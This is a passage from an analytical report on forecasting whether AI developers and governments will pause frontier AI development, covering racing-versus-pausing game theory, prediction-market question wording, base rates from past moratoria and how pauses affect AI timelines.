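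These results are compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two models differ in what is learned and whether anyone can respond. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable their rivals are and cannot respond to what those rivals do next. In the September model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace and can respond by racing. An evaluator inside a company could report either kind of fact. A report that the company has kept to the agreed pace would help to hold the agreement together, but a report that the company is two weeks from overtaking the leader might end it.

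### Enforcing a pause by threatening sabotage

In the September model, a firm deters cheating by threatening to race too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states instead threaten to sabotage the cheater's project. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because no state would trust a treaty it could not verify.

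*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have reason to stop it. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems, bomb the data centre, or threaten other targets.

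Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but insiders and hackers could still get in.

In the two-country example, suppose that a pausing country sabotages a racing rival with probability *d*, and that the racer then gets 0. The expected payoff from racing is (1 − *d*)(10 − 20*p*). At *p* = 10%, pausing is better if *d* is above 37.5%. Even a government that saw no danger would pause if *d* were above 50%. Deterrence is attractive because it can restrain a government that does not believe in the catastrophe, which an assurance game cannot do.

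The main objection is that states could easily misjudge each other. The threat works only if a state can see its rival's projects, distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business, and make clear in advance what it would attack. AI development produces few clear signals. A data centre serving customers looks much like one training a superintelligence, and a breakthrough in algorithms may not be visible.

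Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of large projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 32% of the flagged projects would be bids for dominance. A state that attacked every flagged project would usually hit a harmless one and might start a war. If it waited for certainty, it might act too late, and a rival that expected it to wait would not be deterred.

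*Superintelligence Strategy* recognises much of this. It recommends agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. But states that could agree on all this would have most of what they need for a treaty, and Plan A's verification scheme requires similar access. The threat of sabotage might be more useful as a reason to accept inspection than as a substitute for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also does not expect the standoff to last for decades.

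### From conditions to probabilities

All of these models treat a government or a company as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work, noting that an American president has to think about the next election and so may choose a policy that helps the governing party over two years instead of one that serves the country over twenty. A single payoff also poorly describes the US government in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two AI models off the market under a president who says he opposes controls on AI.

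The formal models of pausing also have only two players, while the United States alone has several leading developers. Suppose any one rival could ruin a pause by racing, so a company will pause only if it is at least 50% sure that all its rivals will too. A single rival then has to be 50% likely to pause, but each of four rivals deciding independently has to be about 84% likely. A shared trigger event would make this easier by linking their decisions, as it did in the four-firm example.

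Beliefs also change, sometimes quickly. Amodei changed his mind about pacing partly because of a single breach. In the two-country example, a government that raised its estimate of *p* from 20% to 40% after such an incident would face an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival and the technology stayed the same. A long period without incidents could reverse the change. A model with a fixed *p* describes the decision at one moment, but for a pause to last, governments have to keep choosing it as their estimates change.

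Even a model with none of these gaps would not give a forecaster the probability of a pause. It can show that both countries will pause if each fears a catastrophe enough and trusts the other enough, but not how likely they are to have that much fear and trust. When pausing and racing are both equilibria, the model also does not determine which one happens.

A forecaster has to get those numbers from outside the model. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both governments come to put *p* above 25%, and a 25% chance that they would then trust each other enough to pause. The chance of a pause by this route is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. Game theory provides the 25% threshold for *p*, but the forecaster has to estimate both probabilities by judging the particular people involved.

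The models are more useful for working out which news should change a forecast. Better detection of hidden training should raise the chance of lasting pacing if developers already consider racing dangerous. If they see so little danger that they would prefer everyone to race, better detection makes no difference in the September model.

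## Forecasting questions, surveys and base rates

Forecasting websites collect many people's estimates of the probabilities that game theory doesn't supply, and the record of past pauses gives some idea of how often pauses happen and how long they last. But nobody can score a forecast that "AI labs will pause" without deciding which labs and work it covers and what evidence would settle it.

### How an idea becomes a question

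A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the rules for settling it. Metaculus, a website that scores its users on the accuracy of their probabilities, hosts *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024). The answer would be Yes if, before 1 January 2026, at least one of the three companies announced that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on a site that uses play money, includes the rule that a pause of any length counts.

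The criteria name three companies, which leaves out Meta, SpaceXAI and every Chinese developer. A pause must be announced to count, but it can be as short as an afternoon, and the company chooses the size of the pause. The company only has to cite safety, so nobody has to determine whether its real motive was commercial, which would have been hard to do for Anthropic's November delay.

A question can instead define the companies by what they have done. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, counts a lab as "leading" if it has carried out a training run in the last two years within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at that time. If the largest run used 10²⁷ calculations, a lab with a run of 10²⁵ would count. This definition can cover new companies, but it also includes developers whose pause would hardly matter. For terms that are hard to define,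 the list suggests a resolution council, a group of people willing to make a subjective judgement. The question can then stay closer to what people care about, but forecasters have to predict how the council will judge as well as what the companies will do.

In January 2025 the Metaculus question had 81 forecasters. Their median was 4% and their mean was 6.7%, so a few thought a pause much more likely than the rest did. By June there were 85 forecasters and the median was 2.5%. By mid-October the probability was 0.1%.

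Some of this decline came from the approaching deadline. If the chance of a pause were the same every month, a 4% chance over a year would shrink to about 2.4% with seven months left and a little under 1% with two and a half months left. The June figure is about what the passing of time alone would produce. The October figure is much lower than that, so forecasters had also become more confident that no pause was coming.

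Traders on Manifold put the same question at 12% on 24 May 2025, almost five times the June figure on Metaculus. Both versions had to resolve the same way, so the wording can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that traders earn little by correcting a small probability. A trader who bet on No at 12% would tie up 88 units of play money for seven months to win 12. Small probabilities on a market can therefore stay too high even when most traders think they are wrong.

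### Testing the wording on the pauses of 2026

The deadline passed without such an announcement. A little over six months later, OpenAI began stopping training runs. A forecaster who extended the June 2025 figure into the following year would have estimated about a 4% chance of a pause in 2026.

That forecast would have been right or wrong depending on the question's wording. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, a contract on an American exchange where people bet real money on events, is much broader than the Metaculus question. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The table applies both sets of criteria to the events of 2026, as if both questions had covered the whole year.

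| Event in 2026 | "All training runs above a certain size" (Metaculus) | Any development, training or research (Kalshi) |
|---|---|---|
| July: OpenAI stops research runs with code execution or internet access | No; OpenAI chose the runs by their tools, not their size | Yes |
| August: OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning | Arguable | Yes |
| August: Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | No; Anthropic chose them by risk | Yes |
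| September: Meta delays its Muse launch | No; Meta is not on the list | No; Meta is not on the list |
| September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Probably | Yes |
| September: OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Probably not; release is neither training nor research |
| November: Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | Arguable | Probably |

The August case comes close to the Metaculus wording. According to Fortune, OpenAI kept its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" on hold while smaller ones continued. This resembles a size limit, but it applied only to reinforcement learning, so it would not have stopped an equally large pre-training run. The September pause fits better because, although OpenAI defined it by capability instead of size, its most capable models probably need its largest runs.

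For the November delay, a judge would have to decide whether postponing a run that has not begun counts as a pause, and find out whether Anthropic had any other run of that size under way. The reason for the delay is easier to settle, because Amodei cited safety in the passage StanislavKrym quoted.

The strict question would therefore have had one probable Yes all year, while the broad contract had its first Yes in July. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* listed the Kalshi contract at 13% on 8 June. Traders thus saw little chance of a kind of decision that became common within weeks. But events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight, so a single Yes does not prove the price was wrong.

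The broad contract relies on *The New York Times* to verify the outcome. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* noted that traders found the question subjective and dependent on media coverage. Under those rules, whether a brief stop to one experiment counts might depend on whether a reporter wrote about it.

A third question, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, counts delayed product releases as well as halted training, if safety is the main reason. The company must have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Meta easily meets that requirement, so its delay of Muse would probably resolve the question to Yes, even though it counts under neither of the other two questions. It is less clear whether OpenAI qualifies, because its shares do not trade on a stock market. The question stood at 25% on 9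 May, but only three people had traded on it.

Such disputes occur even when money is at stake. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) described a bet on whether Polymarket, another prediction market, would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether it was now "live". A partial pause in AI development would raise the same problem, because forecasters could disagree about whether development had stopped.

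### What forecasters expected in 2026

Traders bet on single companies and single orders as well as the whole industry. On 10 October, Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). In early July, after the government's export-control order, they saw a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, according to Orrery's *The market moved*.

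Metaculus has asked more about governments. In early June, its pages for *US restricts compute before 2026?* and *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* listed several related forecasts. An older forecast comes from its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024).

| Question | Date of figure | Forecasters or money traded | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 10 October 2026 | Not given | 40% |
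| US government removes public access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | Early July 2026 | $10,400 | 31% |
| US government controls an American AI company or project before 2029 | 4 June 2026 | 111 forecasters | 23% |
| US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | 4 June 2026 | 106 forecasters | 39.9% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 4 June 2026 | 144 forecasters | 9% |
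| US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5 June 2026 | 110 forecasters | 5% |
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | July 2025 | Not given | 19% |

The June figures predate the Hugging Face breach, the company pauses that followed and Trump's speech in Shenzhen. The breach probably raised the chance of government action and the speech probably lowered it, so the figures are not a reliable guide to opinion in late November.

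The three treaty questions differ mainly in what the countries would have to agree to. Monitoring is easier to accept than a limit, so the broadest question has the highest probability. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in principle to explore would not count for any of the three, because it would neither limit nor monitor development. A clarification to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* required an international AI agreement to be legally binding and have at least three signatories, so a binding treaty between only the United States and China would not count.

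A high probability can also reflect a condition that is easy to meet. In mid-May 2026, traders put a 92.5% chance on Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. A law suspending approvals anywhere in the United States is enough for a yes, although the title suggests a national ban. More than a dozen state bills were under discussion, and Polymarket's summary mentioned a local pause in Oklahoma City. Someone who read 92.5% as the chance of a national halt to data centre construction would greatly overestimate that chance.

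Forecasters were much more doubtful about federal law. On 5 December 2025, the consensus in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that the United States would enact a law before 2026 that substantively regulated AI or authorised such regulation. The figure had been the same six months earlier. The consensus on new export controls for chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025 was 10%, down from 56% at the end of July. If that question had covered 2026 instead, the chip restrictions of November 2026 would have resolved it as Yes.

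A similar Polymarket question, recorded in Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, had 499 traders and accepted any of several provisions, including a limit on how developers train models and a ban on using AI in particular applications, such as dealing with customers. This question could also have resolved Yes without any slowdown in AI development, for example through a law against customer service chatbots that didn't affect training.

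Pauses are also an obvious subject for insider trading, because staff know about them before the public does. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this three weeks later. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes suspicious bets on a model release rather than a pause. Four accounts made a total of more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, and it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

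According to Solflare, the Kalshi contract's rules bar employees of the companies and anyone else with non-public information from trading, but an exchange can enforce such rules only if it can identify the traders.

Traders priced the October bet on Anthropic at 40% sixteen days before the company's prospectus disclosed that pre-training would start late. The bet's wording left room to dispute whether this delay counted as a pause. A trader who had bet on Yes could say it did, while one who had bet on No could reply that a run due to begin in November cannot be paused in October.

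### Forecasts that depend on a pause

In a conditional pair on Metaculus, forecasters give two forecasts of the same milestone, one if a condition is met and one if it is not. Once the condition is settled, the site annuls the forecast for the case that did not happen and can later score the other.

| Condition | Milestone | Forecasters | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts computing power before 2026 | AI systems can develop AI software | 12 | 13 July 2028 (annulled) | 10 April 2027 |
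| Three AI labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 15 | 16 May 2030 (annulled) | 15 April 2028 |

Neither condition was met, so the later date in each pair comes from the annulled question. The gap between the dates is about 15 months for Metaculus' question on computing power and 25 months for its question on the labs. The two pairs use different milestones, so the gaps do not show that a promise by three labs would delay AI more than a legal limit on computing power would. Each gap may also differ from the delay that the policy would cause, because the events that lead to a restriction may affect progress in other ways.

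The design gives forecasters little reason to work hard on the unlikely branch. In June 2025, Metaculus listed a separate forecast of 10% for a joint commitment by three or more labs. Someone who believed that figure would expect the site to score their Yes forecast only one time in ten. Nobody can now find out whether 2028 or 2030 was a good estimate. With 12 to 15 forecasters, two or three newcomers could have moved either date noticeably.

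### A workshop on policies and warning signs

Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered when AI will reach some milestone and how dangerous it will be. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that focused more directly on policies that might slow AI. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and specialists in AI or policy. They began with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. They then identified what might lead to each world and forecast the most important developments. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the results had low to moderate resilience.

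| Development | Median probability |
|---|---|
| US limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Enforced firmware updates that track how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% |
| Restrictions on AI models' access to their own programming interfaces by 2027 | 7% |
| Joint statement by three of the largest labs to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% |
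| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% |

Some of these forecasts can already be compared with events. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs to the government, which seems to satisfy the reporting question, forecast at 15%, within months of the workshop. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a policy can satisfy a question and still be revoked before it has much effect. The 50% forecast of a joint statement looks too high. The White House accord of September 2026 committed six companies to monitoring and audits but did not constrain what they develop, and Amodei and Altman published their November proposals separately.

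The workshop also estimated how much a warning would matter. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. Their overall figure for 2027 was 15%. The chance by 2025 cannot be higher than that, so if *x* is the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025,

(*x* × 0.30) + ((1 − *x*) × 0.10) ≤ 0.15,

which means that *x* can be at most 25%. That is compatible with the workshop's forecast of an 80% chance by 2030 only if participants expected most of the danger to come after 2025.

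The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the definition sets a low bar. A disaster counts if one head of state, cabinet member or similar official in any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council publicly expresses concern about it. The Hugging Face breach might qualify if it were considered a disaster. It led to a voluntary accord with no limit on computing power.

One of the four worlds, "The Pause Perdures", is a lasting pause. In the participants' story, terrorists use AI in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and public outcry leads to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ calculations. China joins because its access to chips depends on it. China is at least five years behind at that point. Amodei now puts its lag at 6 to 12 months, which would give the United States far less room to pause than the story assumes.

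### How often AI companies have paused

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Until 2026 the leading companies had announced no training pause for safety reasons, so anyone using the base rate would have predicted none. In the first eleven months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some kind of training about four times, if the stops after the Hugging Face breach count as one. Only the September pause probably met the strict Metaculus wording.

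If occasions arise at a steady rate of *r* a month, the chance of at least one in the next *t* months is 1 − e^(−*rt*). These are the results for the next six months:

| Period used for the base rate | Any training pause (four occasions) | Strict wording (one occasion) |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2026 | 89% | 42% |
| January 2023–November 2026 | 40% | 12% |

The same record therefore supports estimates anywhere from 12% to 89%. The shorter period is probably the better guide, because the models of 2023 could not break into other companies' systems. But the incidents came close together, and the safeguards companies added afterwards might make the next one less likely. Four occasions are also too few to show whether the rate is steady.

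### Earlier moratoria

Other fields have much longer histories of stopping risky work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

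Berg and his colleagues had no investors or customers to lose, and they deferred only a small part of their research. The company pauses of 2026 were similarly narrow, but a rival that kept working could take business from the company that stopped. Biologists also had a fairly clear idea of what would make the experiments safe enough, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, while AI developers do not yet agree on an equivalent.

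The nuclear test moratorium began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. It had no inspections and consisted of separate national statements instead of a treaty. It lasted almost 34 months, although France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. Its series of tests was large, and it must have begun preparing them while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

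Of the three, this most resembles an AI pause agreed between the United States and China, and it ended as critics of such a pause fear. Yet it outlasted every AI pause so far, despite weak verification and deep distrust. Scientists could detect large explosions from a distance, but a training run inside a data centre produces no comparable signal. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

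In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer raised concern, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause lasted about 38 months, until December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such projects. It did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. The government could easily stop much of this research because it was paying for it. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors, so withholding public grants would not stop it from developing its next model.

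People remember these cases because someone did stop, so they are better evidence of how a pause ends than of how likely one is to begin. A base rate for starting would also have to include failed calls for a pause, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. The two biological moratoria ended when officials or scientists had agreed on rules for resuming, and the nuclear one ended when a government decided it had more to gain from testing. This suggests that once a pause has begun, a forecaster should ask whether there are agreed rules for resuming and whether any participant thinks it has more to gain by resuming.

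## How pause decisions enter timeline forecasts and policy advice

Some forecasters leave pauses out of their AI timelines, while others include the pauses they expect. A reader who compares the two can mistake a disagreement about whether politics will slow AI development for one about how fast the technology can advance.

### Two kinds of timeline

A technically conditional timeline is a forecast of when AI would reach a milestone if nobody chose to slow it down. An all-things-considered timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach it, allowing for laws, wars and pauses.

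In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead acknowledged that the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for political slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Since August 2026 they have all assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative than estimating how likely various levels of slowdown are.

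Their simplest model has no input for a decision to stop. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone arrives around May 2028. A forecaster who expected an eight-month ban on training would have to add it separately.

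The team's term "all-things-considered" can mislead, because Halstead's forecast under that name still assumed that nobody would slow development. He thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, so he lowered it to 60% to allow for mistakes in the model.

Forecasting websites and expert surveys usually produce timelines for when something will actually happen, including any delay from a pause. For example, a Metaculus question about when AI systems will be able to develop AI software resolves based on the actual date, so a forecaster who expects a pause should give a later date. But each forecaster may have a different pause in mind, or none, and readers can't tell which from the median date.

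The right kind of timeline depends on who is using it. A president deciding whether to order a pause needs a forecast of what would happen without one, which still depends on what other governments do. A university planning its computing courses cannot influence that decision, so it needs a date that takes everything into account, including the chance of a pause.

### What a pause does to the probability

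The two kinds of forecast are linked by a formula, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(milestone) = P(pause) × P(milestone | pause) + P(no pause) × P(milestone | no pause).

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 15% chance of a pause. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 is 20% with a pause and 60% without one. The overall chance is then

(0.15 × 0.20) + (0.85 × 0.60) = 0.54.

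A forecaster with these beliefs could publish 60% as a technically conditional forecast or 54% as an all-things-considered one. Matching figures can also hide a disagreement, because another forecaster could arrive at 54% while expecting much faster technical progress. If that forecaster puts the chance of a pause at 40% and the chance of reaching the milestone with a pause at 20%, they must give it about a 77% chance without one.

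The effect of a pause depends on its length. Suppose that without a pause the chance of reaching the milestone is 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2030. If progress stops completely for a year, AI at the end of 2030 is as advanced as it would have been at the end of 2029, so the chance of reaching the milestone by then falls from 60% to 45%. The table gives the results for pauses that finish before the end of 2030.

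| Length of pause | Milestone by the end of 2030 if the pause happens | Overall, with a 15% chance of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 58% | 59.7% |
| One year | 45% | 57.8% |
| Two years | 25% | 54.8% |
| Three years | 10% | 52.5% |

The 20% in the first example corresponds to a pause of about two years and four months. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would lower the chance by only about two percentage points, even if it were certain to happen and every other developer stopped too.

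In this simple model, the start date matters only if the pause is still in effect at the deadline. A three-year pause that began at the end of 2029 would remove just one year of progress before the end of 2030, leaving the chance at 45%.

The pause's starting date matters more if a compute overhang lets developers catch up afterwards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a long agreement to slow down collapsed, developers might start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The next table shows how the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 depends on how fast developers work after a two-year pause.

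| Pause begins | Normal speed afterwards | One and a half times normal speed | Twice normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| End of 2027 | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| End of 2028 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If the pause begins at the end of 2026 and developers work at double speed after it ends, they make up all the lost time by the end of 2030. If it begins two years later, it ends at the deadline, so they have no time to catch up.

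Even a strict pause might not stop progress completely. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, Lifland and four colleagues considered a pause during which companies could use their computers only to serve customers. They warned that companies might generate training data beforehand and save it, and that staff would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

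Catching up after a pause can also affect safety, even if the forecast date stays the same. Two forecasts might both put the milestone in 2030, one after four years of steady progress and the other after a two-year pause and a sprint. Developers would have less time to check each new model during the sprint, though they might have used the pause to prepare.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy's effect

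Comparing a forecast with a pause to one without can give a badly wrong estimate of what the pause would achieve, because a pause is more likely when AI already looks dangerous or seems to be advancing quickly. Suppose we do not know whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, and the figures are as follows.

| | AI is advancing quickly | AI is advancing slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
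| Chance of a pause | 25% | 5% |
| Milestone by 2030 without a pause | 90% | 30% |
| Milestone by 2030 with a pause | 60% | 10% |

A pause lowers the chance of the milestone by 30 percentage points if AI is advancing quickly and by 20 if it is advancing slowly, an average of 25. But five out of six pauses happen when AI is advancing quickly. The chance of the milestone is therefore about 52% given a pause and about 56% given no pause. Someone who took this difference of less than five points as the effect of pausing would conclude that pausing has almost no effect.

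Conditional forecasts can also err in the other direction, by overstating how much a pause delays AI. A serious accident might lead to a pause and also frighten investors, which would slow AI somewhat even without the pause. The gaps of 15 and 25 months in Metaculus' conditional pairs could contain both kinds of error.

### How to ask about a policy instead

Forecasters can reduce this problem by asking about adoption and effect separately. For adoption, they could estimate the chance that the United States limits training runs by the end of 2028. For effect, they could suppose that the government imposes a specified limit on 1 January 2028, whatever else has happened, and estimate how much later AI would reach the milestone. Nobody could fully score the second estimate, because we never see the same world with and without the limit, but it would at least address what a policymaker wants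 to know.

Holding the trigger fixed also helps, because the policy then begins at the same point in every comparison. Lifland and his colleagues did this in a computer model of AI progress. In one version, companies that reach the Automated Coder milestone must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for improving their models' capabilities. The team assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. If research and training now take about half of computing power, as Kokotajlo guesses, the policy would cut their effective share by four-fifths.

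The team runs the model with the same settings and starting point each time, so the difference between the results is the policy's effect in the model. This estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how much progress depends on computing power.

Comparing specific policies can reveal differences that a general question about "pacing" would not. The team also modelled a rule under which companies could use an AI system for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with the computing-power minimums, this rule allows faster progress while AI is less capable and slows it more later. It also has a larger effect if AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the company's newest one.

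The team most wants extra time late in AI development, when AI is more dangerous but could also help more with safety research. Two policies could delay one milestone by the same amount but add that time at different stages, so a forecaster comparing them should ask for the dates of at least two milestones, one early and one late.

Whether a policy slows AI progress also depends on the baseline. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out that "paced" research by AI "might still involve much faster improvements in AI capabilities than today." Progress could be slower than it would have been without the policy but still faster than it is now.

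### What advisers can take from each kind of evidence

Suppose a government asks an adviser whether to adopt the nine-month rule. The adviser could use four methods, none of which replaces the others. Writing a scenario would help the adviser find what the rule depends on, such as inspectors being able to tell which model did a piece of research. Officials could then try to enforce the rule in an exercise, which might reveal that no agency had the necessary access. Game theory could help work out how worried and how confident a rival would have to be to adopt a similar rule. The adviser could also use a forecasting website to estimate the probability that Congress would pass the rule, which the other methods don't provide.

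Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team forced itself to predict exactly what goals the AI would have, even though it thought that prediction had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. If a scenario depends on three independent details, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8%. Officials should therefore use the scenario to check whether a plan still works when the details change, rather than prepare for those exact events.

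According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, but the team kept 2027, partly because changing it would have been annoying. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published its model. Such changes would cause fewer problems for a law that took effect when AI reached a certain capability than for one that took effect in a fixed year.

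### Officials who have read or heard forecasts

The best-documented case is Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read *AI 2027*. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome in May 2025 for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. According to the transcript quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "I don't know. That's a good question." He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

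This is good evidence that a senior official read a scenario and considered its central question, but it does not show that the scenario changed any decision. Vance already held a position on competition with China, and he did not say whether reading *AI 2027* had made him more or less willing to pause.

A month later, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. It focused mainly on beating China, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described unusually serious questions about safety. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of a system that acted independently. Representative Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. None of the questions Transformer quoted mentioned *AI 2027*, so the hearing is evidence that legislators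 had become more interested in the subject, but not that the scenario caused their interest.

Kokotajlo also testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. Six companies had signed the White House accord the day before, so his testimony cannot have influenced the accord.

Forecasts are also often used privately. Forecasting researchers say they have informed AI companies' safety policies and advised American national-security officials, but confidentiality prevents them from giving details. In one public example, which involved a much smaller decision than a pause, forecasts that most existing AI tests would soon become too easy helped persuade a large philanthropic funder to pay for new ones.

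### Forecasts that change the decision they predict

A forecast about what a government will do may affect what it does. If officials read that China will never slow AI development, they may decide that America cannot risk slowing down either, which would help make the forecast true. A forecast of disaster can have the opposite effect. Officials who believe it may prevent the disaster, and the forecast would then look wrong even though it had been useful.

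Critics of *AI 2027* fear the first effect. The writer SE Gyges argued in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that most readers take the scenario as a warning about competition with China, whatever its authors intended. Gyges thinks the thriller-like account of the race overwhelms the safety message, and that Vance's answer shows the scenario failed to make him take a pause seriously. Gyges also objected that the Chinese AI in the story always turns out badly while the American one might turn out well, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same goal. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* describe a similar complaint that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, "hyperstition" the race, meaning they help bring it about by making people believe in it.

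In a note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues denied that they were trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said they hoped the events they described would not happen. But other people may react to the scenario in ways the forecasters did not intend.

A reader who replied to Gyges thought Vance's answer was a success because it treated a pause as a real option. The reader argued that American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade and would normally reject a pause at once. The response to this argument was that officials who see a choice between pausing and beating China will reject the pause every time.

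Other evidence supports the reader's view that the idea of a race was already common. Mark Beall (2025) told the House hearing that legislators were probably numb to countless headlines about America's AI race with China, and that there were really two races, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. He spoke almost three months after *AI 2027* came out, but one scenario could hardly have produced that many headlines. The scenario might still have strengthened a belief that officials already held, or spread the idea of the second race.

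Whether such a story encourages racing depends on which belief it changes more. In the two-country example, a government that sees a 30% risk of catastrophe will pause only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 80% sure, then reads a scenario that makes it less confident in its rival but more worried about AI. If its confidence falls to 60% and its estimate of the risk rises to 40%, it will still pause, because it now needs to be only 50% sure. If its confidence falls to 45% instead, it will race. We can't tell from Vance's answer which belief *AI 2027* changed more for him.

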